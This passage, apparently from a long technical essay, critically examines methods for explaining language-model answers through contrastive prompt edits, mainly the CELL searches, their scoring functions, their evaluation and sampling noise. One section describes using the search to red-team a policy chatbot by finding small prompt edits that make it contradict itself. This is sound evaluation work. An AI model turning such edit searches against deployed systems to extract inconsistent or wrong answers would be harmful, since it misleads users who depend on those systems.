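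Language models vary greatly in how well they detect contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave ten models inconsistent statements about the relative positions of objects on a fictional map. Each model could either infer how two of the objects were related or point out that the statements conflicted. Over 380 trials, Llama-3-8B detected the conflict 9% of the time, GPT-4o 15%, DeepSeek-R1 58% and o4-mini 99%. The task is probably harder than comparing two answers, because a model has to combine several statements before the conflict appears, and the wording encouraged it to answer rather than object. Newer models may do better. Still, the differences are large enough that anyone who reports that "an LLM judge found no contradiction" should name the model.

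*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) comes closer to comparing two responses. It tests language models that check retrieved documents for conflicts before another model uses them to answer a question. Contradictions between two documents were the easiest kind to detect for every model and prompting strategy, while contradictions within a single document were generally the hardest. Most models did slightly worse as the conflicting passages got longer. These results are fairly encouraging for p₂, which compares two texts, but less so for p₁. If an LLM judge replaced the NLI model, the correction would depend on detecting contradictions within a single text, which was generally the hardest task for the models tested.

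Refusals are hard for both kinds of judge to classify. "You should take ibuprofen" and "I can't give medical advice" are compatible as statements, so a strict reader would call the pair neutral. A model may still classify it as a contradiction because one text gives advice and the other declines to. Something like this may have happened in the example about the worst part of the model's job, if guardrails made the original reply evasive. The NLI model classified the two replies as contradictory, but someone can decline to name the worst part of a job and still name the most important part without contradiction. Where refusals are likely, it would be better to detect them separately and use the contradiction score only for pairs where the model answered both times.

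### Preference models and LLM judges

A preference score makes a refusal easier to interpret, since a refusal is usually less helpful than an answer. But helpfulness is a poor guide to whether two answers differ. The score may be near zero when one reply recommends surgery and the other physiotherapy, if both are well argued, and it may be large when the second reply only repeats the first in clearer prose. The score measures which answer is better, so it suits users who want to know what in the prompt made the answer good or bad.

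Even for that purpose, the number can reflect something other than quality. Preference models tend to score longer answers higher, and LLM judges often do too. If an edit halves the length of a response and preference falls, the pair may seem to show which words made the original helpful when those words only made it longer. Recording the length of both responses would expose many such cases. LLM judges that compare two texts can also change their verdict when the texts swap places, so a careful investigator runs the comparison in both orders and discards verdicts that reverse. Averaging several ratings from one judge, as CELL does for the quality of conversations, reduces random variation but not consistent bias.

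Agreement between judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because judges that share biases can make the same mistakes. Rezaee and colleagues asked several language models which facts in a prompt had led to a given sentence of a biography, and checked how often one model's first choice was among another's top-scoring facts. Gemma-2-9B's first choice was among Llama-3.1-8B's top facts 79% of the time, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's was among them only 46% of the time. Someone who had used only the two smaller models would have thought the judgements fairly reliable. These judges were rating attributions rather than differences between answers, so the percentages don't apply to comparing answers, but the same problem arises there. A better way to check a scoring function is to test it on pairs of responses from the user's own application that people have labelled as different or not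 in the respect that matters.

### A classifier for one trait

If the user already knows which trait of the answer interests her, she can measure it directly. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, pass each output to a classifier that detects political leaning, toxicity or negative sentiment, then mask parts of the prompt until the trait's score falls below a threshold. The score works something like the label that free text lacks, and a paraphrase that preserves the trait should not change the score. However, two responses with the same score count as the same even if they disagree about everything else.

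Goethals and colleagues assume that an adequate classifier exists for the trait in question, and their results show why this assumption matters. They had two models, LLaMA 3.1-8B and OLMo-2-1B, write articles from news headlines. A classifier called PoliticalBiasBERT then labelled each article left, centre or right. It labelled LLaMA's articles right-leaning more often than OLMo's. LLaMA may lean further right, or, as the paper acknowledges, its phrasing may have more of the features that this classifier associates with the right. Similarly, in a contrastive pair, an edit that lowers the "right-leaning" score may have changed the article's politics or only its style.

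Their method also samples several outputs from each prompt, so the user has to decide how to combine the scores. For the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", GPT-2 produced stories of widely varying sentiment in 100 runs, most of them negative. Removing "horrible" raised the average sentiment above zero, which met their condition, but many of the stories were still negative. Had they required that very negative stories be rare, the search would have returned a different explanation, or none. Toxic outputs are so infrequent that average toxicity is of little use, so they counted the toxic outputs in 100 runs and required an edit to bring the number below five. Neither choice is wrong, but readers need to know that "the word 'horrible' made the story negative" refers to an average.

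### Distance between embeddings

A user who doesn't know in advance what will change may prefer a measure with no particular trait in mind. An *embedding* model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings should have vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

> s(y₁, y₂) = e(y₁)·e(y₂) / (‖e(y₁)‖ ‖e(y₂)‖),

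where e(y) is the vector for text y. One minus s can then serve as the scoring function. It is zero when the vectors point the same way, which a good embedding model should come close to achieving for the two sentences about radiation therapy.

Rauba and colleagues use this similarity to test whether editing a prompt changes the distribution of a model's responses. They assume that the embedding preserves meaning, in the sense that pairs of texts which people judge equally similar are equally far apart. They tried four embedding models, which gives some idea of how much the choice matters. They asked a medical question with and without an instruction to act in some role. They expected medical roles to make little difference and roles such as "child" to make a large one. The table gives the size of the shift for five of the roles and marks statistically significant shifts (p < 0.05) with "sig."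 The last column uses BLEU in place of an embedding.

| Role | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07 sig. | 0.07 sig. | 0.03 sig. | 0.19 |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.03 sig. | 0.03 sig. | 0.02 sig. | 0.40 sig. |
| Robot from the future | 0.26 sig. | 0.04 sig. | 0.04 sig. | 0.05 sig. | 0.30 sig. |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36 sig. | 0.31 sig. | 0.23 sig. | 0.65 sig. |
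| Child | 0.33 sig. | 0.48 sig. | 0.41 sig. | 0.35 sig. | 0.66 sig. |

Telling the model to act as a doctor had no detectable effect when measured with Ada, but a small, significant one with each of the other three embedding models. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the relative pattern is stable across embeddings. "Child" does rank first with all four, but the lower ranks differ. "Robot from the future" changed the responses more than "doctor" when measured with Ada and Kalm, and less with Jasper and Stella. Effect sizes aren't comparable between embedding models either, since 0.21 is not significant with Ada while 0.03 is significant with Kalm. A threshold chosen for one embedding model therefore can't be reused for another.

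The result also depends on the formula used to compare the distributions. Rauba and colleagues tried six formulas, and the "doctor" effect was significant under only three.

They advise against BLEU because it reacts to small changes in the text. The better reason to distrust it is that it can report a large change where the meaning is identical, as in the radiation example. The "nurse" row, with a BLEU shift of 0.40 against Ada's 0.20, is weaker evidence. The other three embedding models also registered a significant effect for "nurse", so BLEU may have detected a real but slight change that Ada missed. Nobody knows whether it did, because a nurse's answers are only expected to match the default.

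Embeddings are also less precise for long responses, so Rezaee and colleagues compared their target sentence only with the closest sentence of the new response. This shows whether the new response keeps an old claim, but not whether it adds a new one, such as a final warning that reverses the advice.

An embedding also mixes topic, tone and content. When the model acts as a comedian, its jokes may change the answer's embedding a lot even if the medical recommendation stays the same. That is acceptable for testing whether the answer changed in any respect, but testing whether the recommendation changed requires classifying it or checking the two versions for contradiction.

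## How CELL finds contrasts and what its experiments show

A scoring function measures how far two responses differ, but a separate search has to propose the edits to the prompt. Even a short prompt allows far more edits than anyone could try, so *CELL your Model* describes two searches that each try a small number of them. The 2024 version of the paper calls these CELL and CELL-budget. The 2025 revision and IBM's toolkit call them m-CELL (for "myopic") and CELL. m-CELL is greedy, meaning it keeps the single highest-scoring replacement at every step. CELL divides a fixed number of calls to the model among several partly edited prompts.

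### Mask, fill, query and score

Both searches repeat the same four steps. The software splits the prompt into pieces of k consecutive words and masks one piece. T5-large, a model trained to guess missing text, replaces it with new words that fit the rest of the prompt. The software then sends the edited prompt to the model the user wants to explain, and the scoring function compares the new response with an earlier one.

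In IBM's New York example, k is 2, so the question's thirteen words form seven pieces. T5 refilled the piece "way to" as "price to". It refilled "to Los" with the same two words, but the printout still lists that piece among the modifications.

T5 tends to choose words that are likely in context. This keeps most of the edited prompts readable but limits which reasons a search can find. If a chatbot's answer depends on whether the user says she is a nurse, and T5 never fills in a different occupation, neither search will find that dependence. Luss and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the contrasts depends on the infilling model.

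Both searches keep edits small by first replacing one or two pieces and stopping soon after a response passes the threshold. Neither computes the edit distance as it runs.

### The greedy search

m-CELL starts by replacing each piece of the prompt separately, which gives n edited prompts for n pieces. It queries the model with all of them. If the highest score reaches the threshold, that edit is the explanation. Otherwise m-CELL keeps the highest-scoring replacement, tries each of the remaining n − 1 pieces on top of it, and continues until an edit passes or every piece has changed. In the New York example it needed seven calls, one for each piece, because "price to" passed in the first round.

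Luss and colleagues warn that this search could query the model n! times in the worst case, but their pseudocode requires far fewer calls. The rounds have n, n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 1 candidates, which add up to n(n + 1)/2. For thirteen single words, that makes 91 calls, plus at most one per round for the reference response, whereas 13! is over six billion. The greedy search therefore needs many calls for a long document, but a feasible number for a question.

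A more serious problem with the pseudocode is that m-CELL stops comparing new responses with the original response after the first round. From then on, it scores them against the response to the best edited prompt so far. When one passes, m-CELL still outputs the original prompt and response beside the final ones, as if it had compared the two responses.

Suppose the scoring function rates how cautious advice is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold is a difference of 0.5. The table shows two searches that each take two rounds.

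| | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | Last step | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Search B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Search A stops and reports a contrast even though its two responses are almost equally cautious. Search B continues even though it has already found advice very different from the original, so it may add needless edits or fail. For the preference score, the pseudocode also passes the previous edited prompt to the scoring function, so the preference model rates both answers as replies to that prompt instead of the user's original one.

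It is hard to tell how many published explanations this affects, but it can't affect any that m-CELL found in its first round. With single-word pieces and the contradiction score, m-CELL made 38.9 calls on average to explain Llama 2 13B, whereas this experiment's prompts printed in the 2024 version have 7 to 16 words. Many searches must therefore have gone beyond one round. But failed searches take the most calls and may account for much of that average.

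The toolkit may also behave differently from the pseudocode. IBM's *API reference* describes its m-CELL function as looking for a response that is less preferred as a reply to the input prompt, which suggests that the original response remains the point of comparison throughout. But the same description appears under both searches, so it may be a general summary. Users can check the result by scoring the final response against the original before they accept the pair, which requires no further calls to the model they are explaining.

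### The budgeted search

CELL can make at most B calls, where B is its budget. It works in rounds, and each round begins with a set of *seeds*, which are prompts in which one piece has just been replaced. Some seeds are made from the original prompt, so that the search can explore new parts of it. Others are made from prompts the search has already edited, so that it can build on earlier changes. A parameter α sets the share of seeds made from edited prompts, and IBM's default is one half.

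Within a round, CELL makes further edits to each seed, queries the model with all the resulting prompts and scores the responses. If no response passes the threshold, it keeps the best prompts, half as many as there were seeds, and edits each of them again. It repeats this halving a few times and then starts a new round.

With a budget of B = 100 calls, and taking the logarithms in the pseudocode as natural, CELL sets q = ⌊B / log B⌋ = 21, which governs how many edits it makes to each seed. The first round has four seeds, all from the original prompt because no others exist yet. Each gets ⌊21 / (4 × 2)⌋ = 2 further edits, which makes twelve prompts to try, including the seeds. If all fail, the best two of the twelve get ⌊21 / (2 × 2)⌋ = 5 further edits each. The second round begins with eight seeds, four from the original prompt and four from earlier edits. CELL picks those earlier edits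 at random, so it uses the scores only for the halving.

CELL edits its seeds again before it checks any scores, so many of its candidates have two altered pieces from the start. This is why, in IBM's tutorial, CELL's explanation of "play dough" changed two pieces and m-CELL's changed only one. Deleting "What" probably contributed nothing, but CELL doesn't undo unnecessary changes. A user could do this by hand, restoring one piece at a time and checking whether the response still differs.

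When the budget runs out, CELL's pseudocode returns the best pair found so far, even if it did not pass the threshold, so users have to check the score as well as the pair. If no pair passes, m-CELL instead reports that it found no solution. The budget also means CELL may never change the part of a long prompt that matters. Luss and colleagues give the example of a question about a long document whose answer is a few words in the middle.

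### Success, closeness and cost

Luss and colleagues ran their main experiments twice, with different models. In the 2024 version, they explained the responses of Llama 2 13B and 70B to 500 prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of short questions used to study how chatbots handle moral matters. They also explained a small summarisation model's summaries of 250 news articles from the XSum dataset. In the revision, they used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, with 500 prompts and 500 articles. CELL's flip rate in these later experiments was 0.88 to 0.95 with the preference score and 0.58 to 0.79 with the contradiction score, and its edit distances ranged from 0.16 to 0.32.

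The 2024 figures for CELL are very similar and show how much depends on the settings. These are the averages for Llama 2 13B with the contradiction score.

| Words per piece | Search | Flip rate | Edit distance | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m-CELL | 0.74 | 0.15 | 38.9 |
| 1 | CELL | 0.67 | 0.17 | 28.1 |
| 2 | m-CELL | 0.74 | 0.23 | 20.0 |
| 2 | CELL | 0.79 | 0.23 | 22.1 |
| 3 | m-CELL | 0.70 | 0.31 | 13.7 |
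| 3 | CELL | 0.80 | 0.31 | 18.4 |

Splitting the text into larger pieces reduces the number of model calls but makes the edits bigger. In a thirteen-word question, an edit distance of 0.15 is about two words and 0.31 is about four. CELL was designed to save calls, but it uses fewer than the greedy search only when the pieces are single words. With three-word pieces, the greedy search has so few candidates that it uses fewer calls than CELL. For long articles, where a greedy search would need too many calls, Luss and colleagues tested only CELL, and the number of calls rose with the length of the article.

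The preference score needed fewer calls, averaging 9 to 28 across both searches and both Llama 2 models, compared with 14 to 45 for the contradiction score. An explanation took between one and four and a half minutes on a single high-end graphics processor. That is practical for someone investigating a few puzzling answers, but too slow for a chatbot that must explain its answers while the user waits.

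The flip rate measures how often the search succeeds, and it is useful for comparing two searches that use the same model, prompts, scoring function and threshold. But lowering the threshold, allowing more calls or replacing more words at a time can raise it. A method that swapped every prompt for an unrelated question would have a flip rate near 1. Some successes may also be due to chance, since each call draws a new response.

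Luss and colleagues note that earlier methods for classifiers typically flip at least 95% of labels, and they attribute the lower rates here to the difficulty of explaining language models. Many of those methods could also use gradients to choose which words to change. But some prompts may have few contrasts to find. If a model gives the same advice however T5 rewords the question, the failed search shows that the answer was stable under those rewordings. The user would probably like to know this, but the flip rate counts the prompt as a failure.

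Even the difference between the two scores is hard to interpret, because their thresholds are on different scales. In the 2024 version, the preference model favoured the original response over the contrastive one by 0.32 to 0.35 on average, or roughly two thirds against one third. If these averages cover every prompt and use the same scale as the search, the threshold can't have been much above 0.37, because nearly nine in ten prompts passed. IBM's default threshold is 0.5, so users who keep it can expect a lower flip rate.

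Edit distance shows that the two prompts share most of their words. To check that they also share most of their meaning, the 2024 version computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings from BERT, a general-purpose language model. The similarity was at least 0.99 for every model and score. Luss and colleagues credit the infilling model for this, but I doubt that it is the main reason.

With three-word pieces, the edits changed nearly a third of the words, but the similarity was still at least 0.99. The score barely changes when "kill" becomes "go back", so it can't show that an edit preserved the meaning of a question.

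### The comparison with a prompted baseline

In the revision, Luss and colleagues compare CELL with a much simpler baseline, in which they ask the model for a contrast. Between 75% and 85% of CELL's contrastive responses contradicted the original response, compared with 12% to 15% of the baseline's. An LLM judge also preferred CELL's prompts to the baseline's in 51% to 61% of cases.

The difference in the first result is large, and it makes sense that a model would be poor at predicting its own responses. Doi and colleagues found something similar for classification, where most of the one-word edits that untrained models proposed did not change the labels those models assigned. But the comparison favours CELL in two ways.

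One problem with the comparison is that CELL searches with an NLI model, and an NLI model may also count the contradictions. If so, any false contradictions that the search picked up count in CELL's favour, while the baseline had no chance to benefit from them. A fairer comparison would use people, or at least an unrelated model, to decide which responses contradict the original.

CELL also gets many more attempts than the baseline. With the contradiction score, it made between 18 and 31 calls on average in the 2024 experiments and kept the best result. Suppose the baseline could also make 20 attempts, each with an independent 12% chance of success. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts would not be independent, since a model asked the same thing twenty times tends to repeat itself, and for some prompts no edit may work. Still, the published figures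 can't show how much of the benefit comes from CELL's search and how much comes from trying repeatedly and checking the results.

A better prompt might also have strengthened the baseline. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) tests two ways of asking models to edit classification inputs. One prompt simply requests a revision that would change the answer. The other has the model first list the words that led to its answer, then change only those words, as little as possible. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compares several such strategies on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Keeping the model's original prediction in the conversation gave the most faithful edits in 12 of 20 settings. Both papers study classification labels rather than free text, but they show that there are several ways to prompt a baseline, and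 CELL has been compared with only one.

Luss and colleagues had the judge assess only how close the prompts were in meaning, not whether the edit was a good reason for the original response or whether the edited prompt was still a sensible question. The margin was also slight. With 500 comparisons, chance alone would often produce a result between 46% and 54%, so 51% is no evidence of a difference, while 61% is good evidence of a modest one. If the judge can recognise closeness in meaning, its verdict does rule out the possibility that CELL obtained more contradictions merely by straying further from the original prompt than the baseline did.

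Two of the revision's figures are difficult to reconcile. CELL found a response above the contradiction threshold for 58% to 79% of prompts, yet 75% to 85% of its responses contradicted the original. The second figure should be no higher than the first if it covers all prompts, and close to 100% if it covers only successful searches. The ranges overlap, so part of the gap may come from comparing different settings, but Luss and colleagues do not explain it.

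IBM's toolkit documents two versions of the contradiction measure, which may explain this. One returns a number and the other returns only yes or no. Suppose the NLI model gives a pair of responses a 45% probability of contradiction, 35% of neutral and 20% of entailment. A rule that takes the most probable class would count the pair as a contradiction, while a threshold of 0.5 would reject it. Since CELL returns its best attempt even when the search fails, some of its failures could then count as contradictions. The comparison may instead have used newly sampled responses, some of which no longer contradicted the original. Unlike the first explanation, this would mean that some of the contrasts were not repeatable.

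The 2024 version uses a different baseline, in which the model writes a deliberately less preferable response to the *unchanged* prompt. The preference model scored these responses higher than CELL's as replies to that prompt, by 0.16 to 0.26 on average. Luss and colleagues count this as a success for CELL, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a good answer to a different question can score badly as a reply to the original prompt, as "a balanced diet" did.

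One test in the same experiments used different models for the search and the grading. When CELL and m-CELL searched with the NLI model's contradiction score, the preference model still favoured the original responses by 0.21 to 0.25, about two thirds of the difference they achieved when searching for low preference directly. Since a second model also registered a change, the search was not just picking out the NLI model's errors. However, a change of topic would also lower the preference score, so the result does not show that the responses contradicted each other.

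### What the examples look like

We can't judge from averages whether a particular pair is a good explanation, so the printed examples matter. In one from the 2024 version, a user asks what tips poor people can give to rich people so they don't go broke. Llama 2 13B recommends living below one's means, diversifying investments and taking a long-term view. The search changes "rich people" to "other people", and the model recommends putting needs before wants, making a budget and building an emergency fund. The NLI model classifies the two answers as contradictory, but someone could follow all six pieces of advice at once. The edit may well have caused the change from investments to emergency funds, which would be an informative contrast, but not the kind the score was supposed to detect.

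In another pair, a user asks Llama 2 for the best part of its life, and it replies that its greatest joy is watching its children grow. When the question asks for the most interesting thing about its life, it replies that it is an AI and has no life. This pair is more informative than most because the responses actually conflict and the questions are nearly the same. Still, the change of adjective may not explain the conflict, because the model may alternate between the two personas with either wording.

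Luss and colleagues also used CELL for *red teaming*, which means looking for prompts that make a model misbehave. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct to answer questions about a company's rules of conduct, then searched for small prompt edits that made it contradict itself. The search edited prompts in three-word pieces and was limited to 100 calls. The results varied in usefulness.

| Original question | Edited question | Change in the answer |
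|---|---|---|
| Consulting for a competitor, with approval | Consulting for a company outside the group, with approval | No to yes |
| Using an anonymous tip about a competitor's pricing | Using an analysis of a competitor's pricing | No to yes, if the source is legitimate |
| Whether to register a personal laptop used for company business | Whether to allow a personal laptop to be used for company business | Yes to no |

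The consulting questions differ in exactly the detail that would matter under a conflict-of-interest rule, so both answers may be correct. The laptop pair is the most useful of the three. In the first answer the chatbot tells the employee that the policy requires her to register such devices, and in the second it tells her that the policy forbids using them. Someone responsible for the chatbot would want to know which is right, and can find out by reading the policy. The pair is useful for this purpose even if the edit did not cause the change, because the answers contradict each other either way. Red teaming, unlike explanation, needs only the first of the five claims, that the responses occurred.

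In a fourth example, CELL replaced five of the question's seven pieces. The original asks whom an outside company should contact about importing the firm's products, and the edited version asks whom to contact if "you have a company that uses XYZ". The chatbot names a different office in response to the edited version, but with so many changes, the pair doesn't show which one mattered.

### The toolkit and later work

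All these experiments used models available in 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. A stronger model might respond more precisely to a real change in the question, which would make contrasts easier to find, but it might also be less affected by incidental wording, which would make them rarer.

IBM's toolkit ICX360, released in November 2025, made both searches available to anyone with a suitable computer but added no new evidence about them. Its only evaluation measure is for attributions. It alters the parts of a prompt in order of their supposed importance and records the effect on the output. The toolkit has no equivalent for contrastive explanations. In the software's instructions, Wei and colleagues say that the default tests "only test the plumbing", meaning that they check whether the code runs. Slower tests and the tutorials run the methods with real models, but they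 don't measure how good the explanations are.

The default settings in IBM's software also differ from those in the published experiments. The software fills gaps with BART instead of T5, and its default preference model is SteamSHP-large, which is smaller than the SteamSHP-xl model used in the paper. The paper's flip rates and edit distances are therefore only a rough guide to what a new user will get.

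The toolkit also adds a scoring function, used in the "Airline" example, that is easy to misread. According to the reference, the NLI model first classifies the relation between the original *prompt* and the original response. The function then measures how much the probability of that class changes when the new response replaces the original. The model classified "Airline" as neutral towards the question about the best way to travel, and "$1,099" as contradicting it. IBM's commentary concludes that the new response would contradict the original one, but the score does not compare the two responses. It is also unclear what it would mean for a price to contradict a question. The toolkit's separate contradiction score is the better choice for users who want to know whether two responses conflict.

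In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a different prompt-editing method to newer models. They add, remove or replace one recognisable concept in a prompt at a time, then summarise in writing how each kind of edit changes a model's behaviour across many prompts. Adding irrelevant variables to mathematical problems confused GPT-5 but had little effect on Gemini 2.5 models or o4-mini.

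This avoids two of CELL's difficulties, though it doesn't test CELL itself. First, whether a mathematical answer is correct doesn't depend on how an NLI model compares two paragraphs. Second, an irrelevant variable doesn't affect the right answer, so if the model's answer changes, the reason can't be that the edit changed the question. But the approach has a narrower range of uses, since most questions to a chatbot have no single correct answer to check against.

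## Whether the unedited prompt would have given the different answer anyway

CELL reports a contrast once a response to an edited prompt passes the threshold. But the model might have given the different answer anyway if the user had sent the original prompt again. The edit would then appear to have caused a change that was due to chance.

### What "would have answered" means when a model samples

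At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so a model almost always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Sending an edited prompt once is then enough to find out how the model would answer it. An investigator could avoid the problem of random variation by setting the temperature to zero, but she would be studying a different system from the one that gave the puzzling answer. For example, an edit that lowers the chance of "yes" from 51% to 49% reverses a yes-or-no answer at temperature zero, but users of the ordinary chatbot would not notice the difference.

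When a model samples its answers, researchers disagree about what "would have answered" means. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) take it to mean what the same random draws would have produced on one past occasion if something else had been different. A new run uses new random draws, so in their view it shows only what the changed system tends to do. They take the distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separates the general effects of an intervention from what would have happened in a particular case.

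To hold the luck fixed, they have to separate it from the model's probabilities, and for this they use the *Gumbel-max trick*. The software adds a random number U(w) to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

> next token = the w with the largest log P(w | text so far) + U(w).

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below u is exp(−exp(−u)). With this distribution, the chance of selecting each token is exactly the probability the model assigns to it.

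Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three words, and an edit to the prompt changes their probabilities as follows. The noise is the same before and after the edit.

| Word | Noise | Original probability | Original total | Edited probability | Edited total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.20 | 60% | −0.31 | 80% | −0.02 |
| no | 1.30 | 30% | 0.10 | 15% | −0.60 |
| maybe | 0.50 | 10% | −1.80 | 5% | −2.50 |

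When the noise is added to the log-probabilities, "no" has the highest total before the edit and "yes" has the highest after it, so with this noise the edit changes the answer. Normally nobody has recorded the noise, so Ravfogel and colleagues reconstruct it. They draw a total for the word that won, draw lower totals for the others, and subtract the log-probabilities to get noise values that could have produced the observed answer. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of answers to the edited prompt. In the example, it is 50% "yes" and 50% "no", whereas a fresh run of the edited prompt gives "yes" 80% of the time, "no" 15% and "maybe" 5%. "Maybe" never appears in the reconstructions because the edit halves the probabilities of "no" and "maybe", which leaves "no" ahead of "maybe".

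This property, called *counterfactual stability*, means that an edit can change the answer from A to B only if it multiplies B's probability by a larger factor than A's. An edit that doesn't change the probabilities therefore never changes the answer, which is attractive if the worry is that an answer changed only because of a lucky sample.

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) argues that a fresh run of the edited prompt is enough to support a claim about what the model would have said, even on a past occasion. On this view, a language model is a set of probabilities, and how the computer draws from them is an implementation detail. If the software derives its random numbers from the clock, someone who held such details fixed could get one answer to "what would it have said to this prompt?" and another to "what would it have said to this prompt on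 Wednesday instead of Tuesday?", though the day is irrelevant. Beckers proves that if the probabilities are basic, what a model would have said to a different prompt has the same distribution as what it says when someone sends that prompt. The proof relies on every token of a response depending on the whole prompt, so the original run gives no information about a run with another prompt.

Holding the noise fixed also fails to give a unique answer. Many ways of drawing tokens produce the same probabilities, so running the model can't distinguish them, but they give different chances for what the model would have said under another prompt. A common one lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the word on which a random number falls. Given that the model in the table said "no", keeping that random number fixed gives a two-thirds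 chance of "yes" after the edit if the words are ordered "yes", "no", "maybe", and a one-third chance if they are ordered "yes", "maybe", "no". The Gumbel method gives a chance of one half.

Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other methods are possible. They reject the line method because it depends on the order of the words. They defend their own with a 1927 theory of choice by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which each option has a fixed strength plus random noise and the option with the highest total is chosen. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. The method is therefore unique if one accepts Thurstone's theory, but this gives no reason to think that the theory describes how a language model chooses a word.

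Stability alone doesn't require the Gumbel method either. In an example that Beckers discusses, changing the input makes the observed answer impossible and gives the two remaining answers probabilities of 40% and 60% on a fresh run. Stability allows either answer, but the Gumbel method gives them probabilities of 35% and 65%, and nothing in the observed answer seems to justify that shift.

Reconstructing the noise requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position, so it can't be used with the most popular commercial chatbots. Comparing fresh runs requires only the output text, but it takes many runs, since each one shows only one of the answers the model might have given.

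Fixed noise also controls less of a long response than the three-word example suggests. Ravfogel and colleagues tested their method by changing the model rather than the prompt. They altered GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then used reconstructed noise to regenerate 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new sentences mentioned Rome, and unrelated details changed too. In one example, a visitor who had noticed a strange black circle in the museum came across a destroyed silver relief instead. Small differences between tokens accumulate over the text. Each noise value also belongs to a position in the text, so once the new version gains or loses a word, the old noise is applied to unrelated words.

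Beckers also objects that stability makes contrastive explanations harder to find, because the search needs responses that differ from the original and stability favours responses that agree with it. This is true, but the same bias helps rule out edits that have no effect, as another of Beckers's examples shows. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1000 at random, whatever the prompt, and picks 1. With stability, it would also have picked 1 in response to any edited prompt. On a fresh run, it would pick a different number 99.9% of the time, even though the edit did nothing.

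Beckers proposes to count an edit as an explanation if it makes a distant response probable enough. The useless edit would pass that test whenever other numbers count as distant. A stricter version, which Beckers has not yet implemented, also requires the new response to be at least as probable as the original one was. The useless edit passes this too, because all the numbers are equally probable. Anyone who relies on fresh runs of the edited prompt therefore needs fresh runs of the original prompt as well. This comparison is also more useful to someone who wants to know when the chatbot will give such an answer again than a verdict that depends on how the software drew its tokens in one past run.

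### How a search finds contrasts in noise

The risk that a search finds a false contrast depends on p₀, the chance that a fresh response to the unedited prompt passes the threshold. If p₀ is 5%, a single comparison is fairly safe, but a search that tries 50 edits that have no effect has a 92% chance of finding at least one.

This is the same calculation as the earlier one for an NLI model's mistakes, but those were probably correlated. Here each new response is drawn independently and compared with the same original response, so if the edits have no effect, the 92% does not need to be lowered for correlation. The table shows the chance of at least one false contrast for other values.

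| p₀ | 7 calls | 20 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 30% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 52% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |

Seven calls is what the greedy search needed for its New York question, and 100 was the limit in the red-teaming experiment.

The value of p₀ depends on the original response as well as on the model and the prompt. When the user asks whether to confront a friend, the model answers yes in two samples out of three. If she got a "no", a fresh response will contradict it two times in three, so almost any search will succeed within a few calls. People tend to ask for explanations of answers that surprise them, and some answers are surprising because they were unlikely draws. The search finds a contrast most easily for these answers, even though the best explanation for them is chance.

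In Luss and colleagues' later experiments, 75.2% of CELL's contrastive responses contradicted the original at a temperature of 0.25, and 83.8% did at 1.75. More random sampling could have caused the rise by adding false contrasts, but the results don't prove this. The higher temperature could also have made the responses more varied, which would give the search more real differences to find, or less coherent, which would make them harder for the NLI model to classify. Most of the contradictions at 0.25 are probably not due to chance, since chance has only a slight effect at that temperature.

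A sham search would measure how often sampling alone produces a contrast. The investigator runs the search with the same number of calls but sends the unedited prompt every time, then counts the prompts for which a response passes. If the real search succeeds for 70% of prompts and the sham search for 10%, few of the contrasts are due to chance, but most may be if the sham search succeeds for 60%.

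An evaluator can check one explanation by sending each prompt 20 more times and comparing every response with the original one. Suppose 14 of the 20 responses to the edited prompt differ from the original by enough to pass the threshold, and 3 of the 20 responses to the unedited prompt do. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in a thousand. If the counts are 2 and 1, the contrast was probably luck. The response that the search found should not be counted, because the search selected it for passing the threshold.

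### Explaining a rate instead of a single response

Goethals and colleagues build repeated sampling into the definition of an explanation, because just running the same prompt again might produce the change that the investigator is looking for. Write f(x) for the combined score of the outputs sampled from a prompt x, such as the share of ten articles that a classifier labels right-leaning, and τ for the threshold. A *prompt-counterfactual explanation* is a set S of words or sentences in the prompt for which

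> f(x) > τ and f(x with S masked) < τ.

The set must also be *irreducible*, meaning no smaller set within it would do the same. This excludes unnecessary changes, such as deleting "What" in IBM's tutorial, provided the scores are accurate enough to identify them.

The PCE-1 algorithm first samples outputs for the unedited prompt and stops if the score is not above the threshold. Otherwise, it replaces each word with underscores in turn and samples again. Any word whose masking brings the score below the threshold is an explanation by itself. The algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first. Among combinations of equal size, it starts with those whose words lowered the score most when masked alone. It discards combinations that contain an explanation already found, and stops after five explanations or 60 seconds. Because it tests words together as well as separately,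 it can detect redundant phrases.

Goethals and colleagues tried the algorithm on three traits with their LLaMA and OLMo models. The last two columns give the averages for LLaMA and OLMo, in that order.

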